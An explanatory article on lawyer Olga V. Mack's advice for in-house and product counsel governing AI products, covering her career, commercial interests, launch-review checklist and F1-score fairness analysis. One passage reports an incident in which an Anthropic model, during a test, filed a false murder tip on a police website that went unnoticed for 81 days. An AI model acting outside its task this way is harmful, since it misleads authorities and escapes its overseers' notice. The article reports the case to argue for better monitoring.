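# Olga V. Mack on what in-house and product counsel should do to govern AI

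## Olga V. Mack and the job of product counsel

Olga V. Mack is a lawyer, legal technology executive and law teacher who writes columns and books of practical advice for company lawyers. Since 2023, much of that advice has covered what they should understand about an AI product, what they should ask before their company releases it, and what the related contracts should contain. She usually writes short columns based on professional experience rather than research. She also runs a company that sells contract certification and leads a venture that trains product lawyers, so some of her advice concerns things she sells.

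### Career

Mack comes from Ukraine and earned degrees in economics and political science (2003) and law (2006) at the University of California, Berkeley, according to her UC Law SF faculty profile, *Olga V. Mack*. BHBA's speaker biography, *Olga V. Mack*, lists early roles at Yahoo, Visa, the dating company Zoosk and the law firm Wilson Sonsini. She then became general counsel (chief lawyer) of ClearSlide, which made software for sales teams, and was vice president of strategy at Quantstamp, which audits the security of blockchain software.

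Mack then moved from advising companies to running them. She headed Parley Pro, which made software for negotiating and managing contracts. LexisNexis bought it in 2022 and turned it into a product called CounselLink CLM, and Mack stayed on as an executive until 2024. In April 2025 she took over TermScout from its founder, Otto Hanson, according to LawNext's *Olga Mack Named CEO of TermScout* (2025). TermScout had started in 2021 by rating and comparing business software companies' contracts for buyers, and by the time Mack arrived it was selling certificates that a contract is fair.

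In August 2026, Mack was chief executive of TermScout, a teacher at Berkeley Law and a fellow at CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal informatics, according to Above the Law's *Olga V. Mack*, her author page at the legal news site where she has a column. Stanford Law School's *Olga V. Mack* has the heading "CodeX Affiliate", but the biography under it also calls her a fellow. UC Law SF also listed her as an adjunct professor. She has taught product law at both Berkeley Law and UC Law SF.

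### What product counsel do

In-house counsel are lawyers whom a company employs to advise it, unlike lawyers at an outside firm, who serve many clients. The introduction to *Product Counsel* (Go and Mack, 2024) cites the legal scholar Eli Wald, who calls the years before the 1930s a "Gilded Age" for company lawyers. The general counsel of a railroad or a bank had influence with the chief executive and advised on mergers, financing and products. As consumer protection, product liability and later privacy law grew, the work split into specialties.

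Product counsel are in-house lawyers who advise the teams that design, build and launch a product. *Product Counsel*, a guide from the law firm Fenwick, says their purpose is to make sure new products and features comply with laws, regulations and the company's contracts. The job title seems to come from Google. *Best Practices for Product Counsel*, from the legal staffing company Axiom, says Google placed lawyers in its product teams and considered calling them "launch counsel", but chose "product counsel" because the work continues through updates and refinements. Mack's co-author Adrienne Go built a similar team at eBay. In the preface to *Product Counsel*, published by Globe Law and Business, Go describes starting small, with the support of eBay's legal leadership, by attending product meetings and asking engineers to explain their algorithms while trying not to seem intent on stopping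 the launch.

Product counsel handle privacy, commercial and compliance questions for one product, mostly in less depth than the lawyers who specialize in those subjects. A privacy lawyer is responsible for one body of law across everything the company does, a commercial lawyer for its deals, and a compliance lawyer for whether the company can show that it follows its rules. In Stanford Law School's interview *How Agentic AI Is Redefining the Role of the Product Counsel*, Mark Pike, an associate general counsel at the AI company Anthropic, calls the product lawyer "a bit of a miniature GC", a hub who must know enough to spot and frame a problem and be humble enough to see when it belongs to somebody else. Privacy and security used to be the main specialties to call on, but with AI, Pike now also consults lawyers in intellectual property, AI governance and national security.

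An example shows how the work is divided. In *Legal Tech*, a 2024 article in ACC Docket, the magazine of the Association of Corporate Counsel, Go and Mack, writing with Karna Nisewaner, general counsel of Cadence Design Systems, mention a thermostat that gains the ability to predict and adjust to a cold front. Suppose a company already sells the thermostat, and a product manager wants to add this feature using heating records from customers' homes and an outside supplier's model. The product manager decides what the feature should do and whether it would be worth the cost. Engineers choose the model and judge whether the company's systems can run it. A privacy lawyer works out whether the company may reuse the heating records, which reveal when people are at home. A commercial lawyer negotiates the supplier's terms, including whether the supplier may train its own models on those records.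 Compliance staff ask whether anyone can carry out the agreed policy in practice.

Product counsel decide little in this story. They make sure that each of these questions reaches the right person in time, and they combine the answers into one recommendation that the product manager can use. They also look for questions that nobody is responsible for, such as who answers for it if the forecast is wrong and an elderly customer's house goes cold. In a company with a single lawyer, as Go and Mack point out, that person is also the product lawyer, and the hub's only spokes are outside firms.

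Who makes the final decision is less clear. The Docket article says product lawyers should "analyze and recommend" a strategy with business, technology and compliance colleagues, and set up lines of responsibility so that developers and decision-makers answer for results. It gives no rule for when the lawyer advises against a launch and the business wants to go ahead. Pike describes a firmer arrangement at Anthropic, where product teams must speak to a lawyer before going further if certain risks are present, and the legal team does a final review before release of anything involving legal guidance. Still, requiring a conversation does not give the lawyer a veto, and companies differ in how much weight they give that conversation.

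It is also hard to say how common the job is. Go and Mack write that a job search for "product counsel" may return hundreds of openings, and they point to the growth of privacy law as a parallel. Membership of the International Association of Privacy Professionals rose from 20,000 in 2015 to 50,000 in 2019. That is decent evidence that new laws create new legal specialties, but a count of privacy professionals is little help in estimating how many companies have someone doing what the book describes. Pike, who has done the job for years, admits to never having found the right ratio of product lawyers to product managers.

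### AI governance inside a company

AI governance here means the rules, responsibilities and checks by which an organisation controls how it builds, buys and uses AI. The Docket article defines it similarly, as systems and processes that keep AI lawful, ethically sound and in line with the organisation's goals. The mention of the organisation's goals reflects a company's point of view, in which the company governs AI partly for its own benefit.

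"AI governance" often refers to what governments do. A statute such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation binds every company it covers, whatever the company's goals. For product counsel, such laws are a starting point, and governance is the work of turning them into something a product team can follow in its daily work. Governance also differs from technical work on model safety, in which researchers try to measure or change how a model behaves through training, testing and study of its internal workings. The thermostat company does almost none of this. It chooses which model to buy, what to use it for, whose data to feed it, who reviews its errors and who may switch it off. The two kinds of work overlap slightly, since Go, Mack and Nisewaner want product lawyers to work with product teams on how reliable and accurate a model is, and to have the system tested in different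 conditions before launch. The lawyer's role in that testing is to ask for it and act on the results.

In *AI Governance Isn’t Failing. It’s Just In The Wrong Place* (2026), a column for Above the Law, Mack argues that companies make their real AI governance decisions in contracts rather than in policies.

Mack is concerned with the harms of ordinary commercial products. The Docket article names disputes over who owns intellectual property, breaches of privacy, biased decisions, regulatory penalties and damage to reputation. LegalTechTalk's *A conversation between Olga V. Mack VP & CEO of Counsellink CLM*, an interview from the LexisNexis years, gives much the same list: inaccurate output, data privacy, bias, effects on employees and customers, and legal and financial penalties for getting these wrong. Mack does not appear to have written about catastrophic risk, such as AI that enables mass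 killing or escapes human control. The closest Mack comes may be the end of the Docket article, which urges lawyers to think past immediate compliance to the dilemmas that will come as AI grows more autonomous. This omission matters more for a product lawyer at a company that trains the most capable models than for counsel to a thermostat maker, because the former's list of specialists, as Pike's shows, already includes people who work on national security.

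### The main texts

Mack was writing about AI products early in the current wave. In the May 2023 column *Balance Innovation and Legal Risk in AI Product Development*, Mack (2023) told company lawyers to acquaint developers with the social and ethical implications of their work. According to Go, Mack proposed that same year that they write a book together on product counselling.

*Product Counsel: Advise, Innovate, and Inspire* was announced as *The Rise of Product Lawyers* on ACC Docket's author page, *Olga V. Mack*, and the UC Law SF profile still lists it under that title. The publisher dates the book to September 2024 and the bookseller Wildy to October. It sets out the Product Counsel Framework, a method for giving legal advice throughout a product's life. AI is not its main subject, and the chapter on emerging technologies, the last before the conclusion, takes up about four of some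 225 pages. The longer chapters before it, on risk, data, consumer protection and contracts, apply equally well to products that don't involve AI. Most of the guidance on applying the method to AI is in the Docket article, which appeared the same year. The article also presents the framework as something Go and Mack developed specifically for emerging technologies like AI, which is hard to reconcile with the book's table of contents. Mack's *Legal Operations in the Age of AI and Data*, also from Globe Law and Business, covers how legal departments run themselves.

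Most of Mack's specific advice on AI appears in the columns. *7 Questions In-House Counsel Must Ask Before Launching An AI Product*, from about August 2025, is a checklist for reviewing a product before release. *Bridging The Gap* argues that company lawyers must understand how AI works as well as the law that applies to it. The column on contracts followed on 8 June 2026, then *Legal AI Needs An Escalation Layer* and *AI Contracts Are Quietly Becoming The Best Product Documentation* in August. In several other columns from that summer, with titles like "Matthew Thomas Is Right", Mack endorses another lawyer's opinion.

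### Commercial interests

TermScout's main certification product is a badge called TrustMark. A software seller submits its standard contract, TermScout assesses it with software and expert review, and if the contract qualifies, the seller can show the badge to buyers. TermScout charges from $10,800 a year for one agreement. Sellers on the more expensive plans can add an "AI Supplement", which assesses the contract's AI terms, for another $3,000 a year. Companies that want to analyse contracts for their own decisions can subscribe to a separate product, Certify, which has a standard minimum price of $27,000 a year.

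So the company whose contract is being rated pays for the rating, as bond issuers pay the agencies that rate them. To earn the badge, according to TermScout's *TrustMark™*, the contract must still be rated as balanced or favourable to the customer, be reasonably clear and contain none of a set of designated "Deal Breakers". A seller whose contract fails gets the findings but no badge. TermScout also warns buyers that the badge does not guarantee legal compliance or replace their own review.

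Mack's columns clearly overlap with her job at TermScout. When she took the job, she told LawNext that contracts "should accelerate business, not slow it down", and in her June 2026 column she argues that more detailed AI terms help deals close faster. A reader who agrees is more likely to become a TermScout customer. However, Mack had worked in contract software for years before joining the company, so her conviction may well be older than the product. The column also discloses her position in the author's note at the end.

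The second interest is in training. Mack leads Product Law Hub, which Go co-founded, according to UC Law SF's *Adrienne Go*. Product Law Hub offers an AI tool called Coach Frankie that takes lawyers through invented product problems. Its sign-up page, *Become a Certified Product Lawyer*, promises that credential to people who train with the tool, but describes the programme as still in development and invites readers to join a waiting list. Go also teaches product counselling at UC Law SF, with *Product Counsel* as the main text. Much of the teaching material for this young discipline therefore comes from the two people promoting it.

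Mack tried Frankie out on students in a UC Law SF course in the autumn of 2025 and published the results herself. Mack (2026), in *What We Learned When Law Students Worked Alongside an AI Coach*, reports that students did better and stayed more engaged when the tool asked questions and let them attempt an answer first, while some of the more advanced students wanted less guidance and more argument. The account doesn't give the number of students or compare them with a class that didn't use the tool, and Mack was the teacher, the evaluator and the head of the venture behind the product. The account is still more candid than advertising, since Mack records that students found Frankie frustrating when it was directive or repetitive, and that bugs and repeated prompts made them lose trust in it faster than hard questions did.

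## Advising engineers: when lawyers should join and what they must understand

Mack wants product counsel to join an AI project while engineers are still choosing the data and the model. She argues this most fully in *Bridging The Gap*, an Above the Law column. The column is undated, but its author biography matches the one she used between August and November 2025. It opens with lawyers who say they only need to know whether a system is legal, not how it works. Mack compares them to a pilot who takes no interest in the engines.

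### The case for joining early

The argument starts from the claim that legal exposure comes from technical choices. Engineers make many of these choices in building an AI product, and each may have legal consequences. For example, if the thermostat company's engineers decide that the forecast needs heating records for every minute rather than every day, the company will hold a log of when each customer is out, and nobody in the legal department will have approved it.

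Mack then argues that teams make these choices early and can change them cheaply only for a while. Once the product is live, the same problems become costly and public. Her evidence is two projects from her own career. In *How I Became The Lawyer My Product Team Trusts*, also for Above the Law, she recalls missing a key feature because nobody had brought her in early enough. Fixing a compliance problem then required expensive changes. On the other project, she worked with engineers to design a feature with heavy compliance requirements, and the team avoided rewrites. She names no companies and gives no costs.

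The law firm Barnes & Thornburg independently describes the same pattern, drawing on an interview with Erika Sylvester, general counsel of the healthcare AI company Authenticx. The firm says that by the time lawyers review an AI product, the business has already selected the data and designed the processes. This professional opinion supports Mack's, but the firm sells legal advice and, like Mack, gives no figures.

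The point about cost is strongest for companies that train their own models. A company that rents a model from a supplier can never change the training data, but a week before launch it can still rewrite the model's instructions or send more of its output to human reviewers. It cannot easily change suppliers, so its lawyers need to be involved before it chooses one.

Mack also argues that AI systems keep learning and adapting after release, which blurs the line between design and use. This is too broad, because many commercial models do not learn from the people using them and change only when the supplier issues a new version. Even an unchanged model can get worse as real-world conditions become less like the data it learned from, which engineers call drift. The law also changes. Karabin (2025), in *What in-house attorneys can do to keep up with ever-changing AI laws*, reports on a November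 2025 column in which Mack warns that a product may be lawful at launch and face new obligations before its first update.

Taken alone, this supports keeping lawyers on after launch more than bringing them in early, because early advice also goes out of date. According to Karabin, Mack's answer is to build flexibility into the product through modular design, configurable features and adaptable reporting, which engineers have to plan for from the start. If the thermostat company stores each customer's records separately, it can comply with a new deletion rule without rebuilding the forecast.

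Mack leaves out how much of a lawyer's time early involvement takes. Product teams drop many of their ideas, so a lawyer who attends every early meeting will spend hours on features that never ship. A company with one lawyer has to choose which meetings the lawyer attends, and could reasonably start with those about features that use personal data or make decisions about people.

### The hiring tool and the art generator

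Mack cites two tools, without naming them, as examples of what happens when legal and technical teams work in isolation: a hiring tool that learned to prefer one gender, and an art generator whose makers trained it on copyrighted images without permission.

The hiring tool closely resembles one at Amazon. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon had started work in 2014 on an experimental system that gave job applicants between one and five stars. The system learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and it marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Amazon noticed the problem by 2015 and edited the program to treat such terms neutrally, but could not rule out that it would discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. It said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

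The Amazon case supports Mack on the importance of training data and the difficulty of repairing a model afterwards, but it does not support her account of the cause. Reuters did not report that Amazon's lawyers were absent, and Amazon found the fault itself before relying on the tool. A lawyer or an engineer who asked in 2014 whose résumés the system would learn from might have saved two years of work.

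Several art generators fit the other description. Stability AI trained its Stable Diffusion model on images from LAION-5B, a public dataset of links to pictures across the web. A group of artists and the photo agency Getty Images each sued the company in 2023. The founder of Midjourney, a competitor, told Forbes in 2022 that his company had not sought consent from living artists. The companies knew they had no permission, but it was unclear whether the law required it. In the London case, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain, and in November 2025 a High Court judge ruled that the model was not an infringing copy. A lawyer who joined early could have warned Stability AI that lawsuits were likely and helped it estimate the cost of licences, but could not have told it who would win.

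### What counts as dual fluency

Mack calls the combination of technical and legal understanding "dual fluency", and it requires only modest technical knowledge. Lawyers should be able to follow a conversation about training datasets, model architecture (how engineers have structured the model) and performance testing. In her column, Mack tells them to find out whether a model is generative or predictive, how the team trained it, and how the team will test it for fairness and accuracy.

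The legal risks depend on the type of model. A predictive model that scores job applicants can discriminate against them, while a generative model that produces text or images can copy someone's work or invent a damaging story about a real person. A lawyer can use the training history to check whether the company had the right to use the data, and the test plan to see what evidence the company will have if a regulator asks.

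Mack learns all this by spending time with engineers. She advises lawyers to attend demonstrations, sit in on technical reviews and ask teams to explain how their systems reach decisions. At one software company she used the product herself, broke features on purpose and shadowed customer support to hear what users complained about. When she first heard the term "API" (the interface through which one program uses another), she nodded, looked it up later and then asked the engineers to explain it. To keep up with the law, she recommends automated alerts, briefings from outside advisers and industry groups, covering every market where the product might operate.

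The lawyer then has to turn the law into specific instructions engineers can follow. For example, Mack says that telling a team to be mindful of privacy laws helps nobody, so she tells them to update the consent screens to meet the General Data Protection Regulation and attaches marked-up screenshots.

### The F1 score

Mack comes closest to showing dual fluency in numbers with two 2024 columns for Above the Law on the F1 score, a measure of how well a classifier (a model that sorts things into categories) performs. *The F1 Score* is for legal departments buying software to search documents or analyse contracts. *Harnessing The F1 Score*, published later that year, is for product counsel whose companies build such systems.

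The score combines two fractions:

- Precision (P) is the number of correct selections divided by all the selections the tool made.
- Recall (R) is the number of correct selections divided by all the items it should have selected.
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R), the harmonic mean of the two.

A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers. If a tool finds only one in ten of the documents it should, but every document it picks is correct, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.1. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, which sounds tolerable, but F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.18.

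In an invented example of what the score can hide, an employer tests a hiring tool on 1,000 past applicants, half from group A and half from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Qualified | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Selected by the tool | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Selected and qualified | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Selection rate | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
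| Recall | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| F1 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

If the engineers report only the overall F1 of 0.67, the lawyer cannot see that the tool works much better for group A. It misses 15 of the 50 qualified people in group A and 25 of the 50 in group B. The "four-fifths" rule of thumb, a common legal check that US agencies adopted in 1978, would not detect this difference either, because it compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups, and here the rates are equal. The bias audits that New York City began to require in 2023 also rely on such comparisons.

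The lawyer should first ask for precision and recall for each group, and then ask who decided which applicants were qualified. If past managers did, the test may reflect their prejudices. The lawyer should also ask how sure the engineers are of the result. With only 50 qualified people in each group, a gap this wide would appear by chance in roughly one in 20 tests even if the tool were equally good for both groups. A larger test would help show whether the gap is real. Someone also has to judge how harmful each kind of error is, because F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, while rejecting a qualified applicant does a very different harm from wasting an employer's time on one interview.

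The engineers may suggest a simple fix, such as lowering the passing score for group B. US civil rights law forbids employers from using different cut-off scores by race or sex in employment tests, and a court could well treat a screening tool as a test. The team would need another remedy, such as better training data or human review of rejected applicants. Dual fluency helps here because an engineer might not know the rule, and a lawyer who had seen only the overall score would not know that anything needed fixing.

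Mack acknowledges this limit in the column for product counsel, where she writes that F1 gives no insight into performance across groups and that this matters for fairness. She recommends testing on diverse data, but that is not enough here, because the test data were already split evenly between the groups and the overall score still did not show the gap. She does not tell lawyers to ask for a separate score for each group. The technology writer Kate O'Neill comes a little closer to this in ACC Docket's *How Corporate Counsel Can Balance Innovation with Oversight*. She recommends regular audits with outside experts and tests for demographic skews in a system's decisions, though an auditor who looked only at selection rates would still pass this tool.

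Mack also contradicts herself on correct rejections. She writes that F1 captures accuracy in identifying them and, a few lines later, that it does not reflect them well. The F1 formula leaves them out, which is part of its appeal. A tool that rejected all 1,000 applicants would be right 90% of the time, but its recall would be zero.

### "Yes, if" and the role of judgment

In *Start With ‘Yes, If’* (2025), another column for Above the Law, Mack advises lawyers who find such a problem to replace "No, we can't" with "Yes, if we …", followed by the conditions that would make the idea lawful. When a team wanted to scrape public data for an AI project, she asked what they were trying to achieve, and together they looked at licences and open datasets instead. When a rewards programme came close to being an illegal lottery, she suggested contests of skill.

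There is good reason to avoid yes-or-no answers. *{ End Bracket }*, a Microsoft column for software developers, describes a hypothetical program that contacts its maker to check for updates, at a time when laws against spyware might cover that. If developers ask their lawyers to guarantee that the program is not spyware, "no" is the only answer that can never prove wrong. A better question is what the program would need to do to be legal. Like Mack, Fenwick tells product counsel to look for alternatives that meet the team's needs with less risk.

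The conditions make "Yes, if" safe, and they need as much care as a refusal would. Stability AI used LAION-5B, an open dataset, and still ended up in court. Mack's team would have needed to ask how the makers of an open dataset had obtained its contents. Also, the team reaches its goal in every story in her column. She accepts that some risks are not worth taking but gives no example of a project she stopped, so a reader learns little about when "Yes, if" should become "no".

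In a 2026 column for Above the Law, Mack argues that the lawyer adds judgment. Her example is a product review in which engineers want to move fast, marketing has started on launch materials, and the law is unclear. The team needs help deciding whether to go ahead, slow down, narrow the product, add safeguards or accept the risk, rather than a lecture on the law. "Correctness is input," she writes. "Judgment is deciding what to do." Two lawyers may agree on the law and still recommend different things because they weigh the consequences differently.

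Other company lawyers take a similar view. In Bloomberg Government's *When Legal Thinks Like the Board, Speed Might Beat Perfection* (2025), a general counsel measures in-house success by its effect on the business rather than by airtight analysis. But the lawyer still has to get the law right, which is demanding. The hiring team cannot exercise good judgment about group B if its lawyer is wrong about the law on cut-off scores.

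Mack thinks judgment is becoming more valuable because AI now produces research, summaries and drafts in seconds. Junior lawyers have traditionally built their instincts by doing repetitive work and watching senior colleagues, and she warns that they may stop developing judgment altogether if they hand too much of the reasoning to AI too early. She says she already sees people accept the first plausible answer without examining its assumptions. This is personal observation, and she does not compare lawyers who use AI heavily with lawyers who don't.

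She also thinks AI could speed up the learning by simulating decisions and making lawyers compare options. Her classroom trial of a tool called Frankie cannot show whether she is right. The column ends with an invitation to join Frankie's early access list.

### Hiring for a design role

Mack argues that if product counsel are to influence what engineers build, companies must hire them for that. In *Hiring The Wrong Product Counsel Is A Silent Product Risk*, an undated column for Above the Law, she calls product counsel "a design role". She complains that companies still recruit a privacy expert, a commercial generalist or someone who has worked in technology, and hope they will develop product instincts. A strong law school and a prestigious firm do not show whether a candidate can help a product manager think through how a feature might fail, or make a decision when the documentation is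 incomplete. The harm from a poor choice appears slowly, as problems build up in product decisions.

Her solution is a job description that sets out the work, including how the lawyer will collaborate with engineers and reason about technology that behaves unpredictably. She links to a template and again promotes Frankie. She offers no evidence that companies hiring this way get better products, and a job description cannot measure judgment. Interviewers who look for judgment without a fixed test may favour people who resemble themselves. A work sample would be fairer. A company could give every candidate the hiring tool's overall F1 score and see what each one asks for next.

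### Privilege

Two difficulties arise when lawyers work this closely with engineers. Both are general problems for in-house lawyers, and nobody appears to have criticized Mack in print over either.

Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential legal advice from courts and opponents. It does not cover business advice, and Mack wants product counsel to give both at once. US courts disagree about when privilege protects a message that mixes the two. In a 2014 case about the contractor Kellogg Brown & Root, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., protected communications if legal advice was one of their significant purposes. In 2021, the appeals court that covers California ruled in *In re Grand Jury* that legal advice must be the primary purpose. The Supreme Court agreed to hear the California case but dismissed it in January 2023 without deciding it.

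In lawsuits over its painkiller Vioxx, the drug company Merck claimed privilege for about 30,000 documents. It argued that drug companies are so heavily regulated that almost everything its lawyers commented on was a legal matter. The court's special master, reporting in 2007, rejected many of the claims. Where Merck staff had sent a draft to lawyers and other colleagues at the same time for comment, he generally found that the primary purpose was not legal advice. A product lawyer who comments on a shared design document is in much the same position as Merck's lawyers were.

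It is best to separate legal from business advice wherever possible. Product counsel can put a legal analysis of the hiring tool in its own message, send it only to those who need it, and discuss the interview budget elsewhere. They can write everything else assuming that an opponent will read it. The company gives up less protection than it might fear, because privilege never covered the underlying facts, such as the tool's error rates. A record showing that the team found and fixed the gap may also help in court. But this separation is hard to maintain in the informal chats and quick marked-up screenshots that Mack recommends, and it will not work everywhere. In the 2010 *Akzo Nobel* case, the European Union's highest court refused to extend privilege to in-house lawyers' advice in EU competition investigations, reasoning that lawyers who depend on an employer are less independent than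 outside lawyers.

### Independence

That ruling leads to the other difficulty, which is whether a lawyer who helps design a product can still judge it fairly. Mack says she has defended her teams' design choices to executives, and treats this as a way to build trust. Having defended a design may also make it harder to tell those executives later that it was a mistake. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw asked business students to divide research money between a company's divisions. When a division did badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it more money in the next round than students who had inherited the choice. A lawyer who proposed a safeguard may be similarly slow to admit that it isn't working, although an experiment with students and imaginary money is only indirect evidence.

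Pressure from colleagues adds to this. On *Community Perspectives*, a discussion series on the legal website Legal.io, an anonymous company lawyer describes a culture of "getting the client to YES". Business units twice went over the lawyer's head to get approval for something the lawyer had advised against. Mack's early column on AI products cites a finding that nearly 87% of general counsel see themselves as the conscience of the company, but this self-description is weak evidence of how they act when a launch is at stake.

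Keeping lawyers at a distance does not guarantee their independence, however. Anton Valukas's 2014 investigation into faulty ignition switches at General Motors found that company lawyers had handled claims over fatal crashes for years without alerting the general counsel. These lawyers were litigators who had no part in designing the switch, so they had the distance that product counsel lack.

A better protection is to keep the advice separate from the decision. Another anonymous contributor to *Community Perspectives* tells business colleagues that the lawyer advises, while they decide and are responsible for the risk. If they go ahead against advice, the contributor informs the general counsel, who sometimes calls them, occasionally goes to the board, and sometimes asks only for a short memo. Mack's product lawyers, who already recommend rather than decide, could work this way. For the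 riskiest products, a lawyer who had no part in the design should also review the result, and a company with only one lawyer would have to pay an outside firm to do it.

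## Reviewing an AI product before launch and overseeing it afterwards

A launch review is the legal and risk check of a product before its release. Mack wrote a seven-question checklist for this review in Above the Law in August 2025. She words the questions as if the lawyer were interviewing the product ("Where Did You Learn This?"), but the answers have to come from engineers, suppliers and test records. She bases the list on successful AI launches she has seen but doesn't name any of them. She gives each question only a few sentences and seldom explains what would count as a good answer.

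Suppose a software company is about to release a tool that scores job applications, which employers will use to decide whom to interview. The company rents a language model from a supplier and has adjusted it using old applications from its customers.

### What the tool is and where its data came from

Mack first asks for a plain-language description of the system that covers whether it generates content or makes predictions, which decisions it influences and what business need it meets. The team might describe the hiring tool as an assistant that helps recruiters set priorities, but that description is misleading if recruiters never open an application that scores below 60. The best evidence is a trial log showing how often recruiters read low-scoring applications and how often they overrule the score.

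The answer also affects which laws apply. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, compares California's and Colorado's rules on automated decisions, both of which take effect on 1 January 2027. California's rules cover a tool only if the employer uses its output to decide without human involvement. A recruiter counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the score, review it alongside other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. Colorado's rules apply whenever the score is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The hiring tool could fall under Colorado's rules for nearly every customer in that state, but under California's only where recruiters follow the score without checking it.

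The second question is about data provenance, meaning where the training data came from and on what terms the company obtained it. Mack says intellectual property disputes, privacy claims and regulatory investigations often depend on this. The lawyer needs a list of datasets, each with the contract or notice that permits its use. For the old applications, that means the customers' contracts and the privacy notices applicants saw when they applied. For the rented model, the company has only the supplier's documents and promises.

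Data with good provenance can still be unsuitable, as Amazon's abandoned hiring tool showed, so the lawyer should also ask whose past applications the data contains and who was hired.

### Which rules apply

Mack tells lawyers to map every jurisdiction where the product will operate. Two of the most prominent AI laws have changed since she wrote this.

The European Union's AI Act treats AI used in recruitment as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, according to the National Law Review.

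Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It drops the old act's duty of reasonable care and its annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, and sets penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The official summary, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), lists the duties that begin on 1 January 2027:

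- The software company must give employers documentation of the tool's intended uses, categories of training data, known limitations and instructions for human review.
- Employers must tell applicants that they use the tool. If it contributes to a rejection, they must explain its role in plain language within 30 days and let the applicant request human review.
- The software company and the employers must both keep records of their compliance for at least three years.

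The details are less settled because the state's attorney general must adopt rules before 1 January (Colorado Attorney General, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*), and these were still in draft at a hearing on 26 October. On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations (*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026). A lawsuit by the AI company xAI, pending in May, could also delay the law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

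A lawyer who answered Mack's third question the day her column appeared would later have had to revise the answer for both places, so each entry on the map needs a date and a person who keeps it current.

### Fairness, explanations and ownership

Mack's fourth question is how the system performs across demographic groups. She did not tell lawyers to check this in her 2024 columns on the F1 score, but she had already warned in Above the Law's *Ethics And AI For Corporate Counsel* (2022) that AI used to evaluate résumés or interviews could lead to biased hiring.

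For the hiring tool, good evidence would be separate scores for each group, from a test the team planned before it saw the results. Mack wants tests designed to find problems, but she doesn't say how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The company should set a limit before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to accept whatever gap it finds.

The team must also know which applicants belong to which group, but many companies avoid collecting such data. The European amendment may help, since it extends the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). In California, good test results can reduce an employer's duties. Zweifel-Keegan notes that an employer need not offer applicants an opt-out or a human appeal if the tool only assesses their ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not discriminate unlawfully.

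Fifth, Mack asks whether the company can explain the system's decisions. She wants technical documentation for auditors, plain summaries for users and thorough internal records. She claims that black-box models, whose reasoning nobody can follow, "won't survive scrutiny" in hiring. Her claim goes further than Colorado's law, which requires employers to describe the tool's role in a decision but does not ban models that are hard to interpret.

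A lawyer can test the explanations by picking a few rejected applications and asking for the reason for each. If the stated reason is a lack of payroll experience, engineers can add that experience to the application and run it again. If the score does not change, the explanation is probably wrong. Language models are good at writing plausible reasons that had nothing to do with the result.

The sixth question covers who owns the outputs and the data trail. When someone applies to two employers that both use the tool, may the company reuse the score from the first application for the second? How long does it keep the applications? The evidence is a record of where each kind of data is stored, who can see it and when the company deletes it, plus a trial deletion to show that the process works. Colorado's three-year rule means the company cannot delete everything when a vacancy closes. The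 supplier's contract must also be consistent with these answers.

### When something goes wrong

In her last question, Mack asks for a response plan with escalation protocols, designated decision-makers, draft responses to regulators and a strategy for notifying users. She says companies should test the plan before they need it. The plan takes effect only when somebody notices a problem.

A case from 2026 shows why that matters. On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, saying it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and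 confirmed that it had never reached investigators.

Named decision-makers and draft letters could not have helped anyone notice the tip sooner. Anthropic needed a record of every form the model submitted, an automatic alert when it contacted a police or government site, and somebody responsible for reading those alerts promptly. It also needed a deadline for telling the people affected. Fortune does not report how much of the 81 days passed before Anthropic found the tip, so the delay may have been in detection, reporting or both. The tip also came from a test rather than a product launch, so a plan that takes effect on launch day would not have covered it.

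Failures of the hiring tool would be even harder to see, because a qualified applicant who is rejected rarely knows that the score was wrong. Recruiters can find such errors by reading a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the scores. In the invented test of 1,000 applicants used earlier to explain the F1 score, the tool rejected 920 people, 40 of them qualified, so a sample of 100 rejections would include about four qualified people. A sudden jump in that number would reveal a serious fault. Detecting smaller problems takes far more reading. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between the two groups in that test, recruiters would have to read about 1,400 rejected applications from each group. Rerunning the original fairness test every time the supplier changes the model takes less work, but it will not show whether the applicants have changed.

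### Oversight after launch

Mack's early advice on oversight, published in Above the Law in May 2023, was to educate product teams, write policies, run exercises that simulate risks and prepare documentation for investigating incidents. The 2024 ACC Docket article by Go, Mack and Nisewaner turns this into a continuing system by adding clear lines of responsibility, checkpoints during development, and audits and monitoring after release. It also calls for regular staff training and for product lawyers to work with IT, product development and human resources.

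The three authors present all this as an application of the Product Counsel Framework, but the article does not set out the framework's stages. It refers only loosely to early development, later development and the period after deployment. It also leaves unclear what the framework adds to ordinary compliance work.

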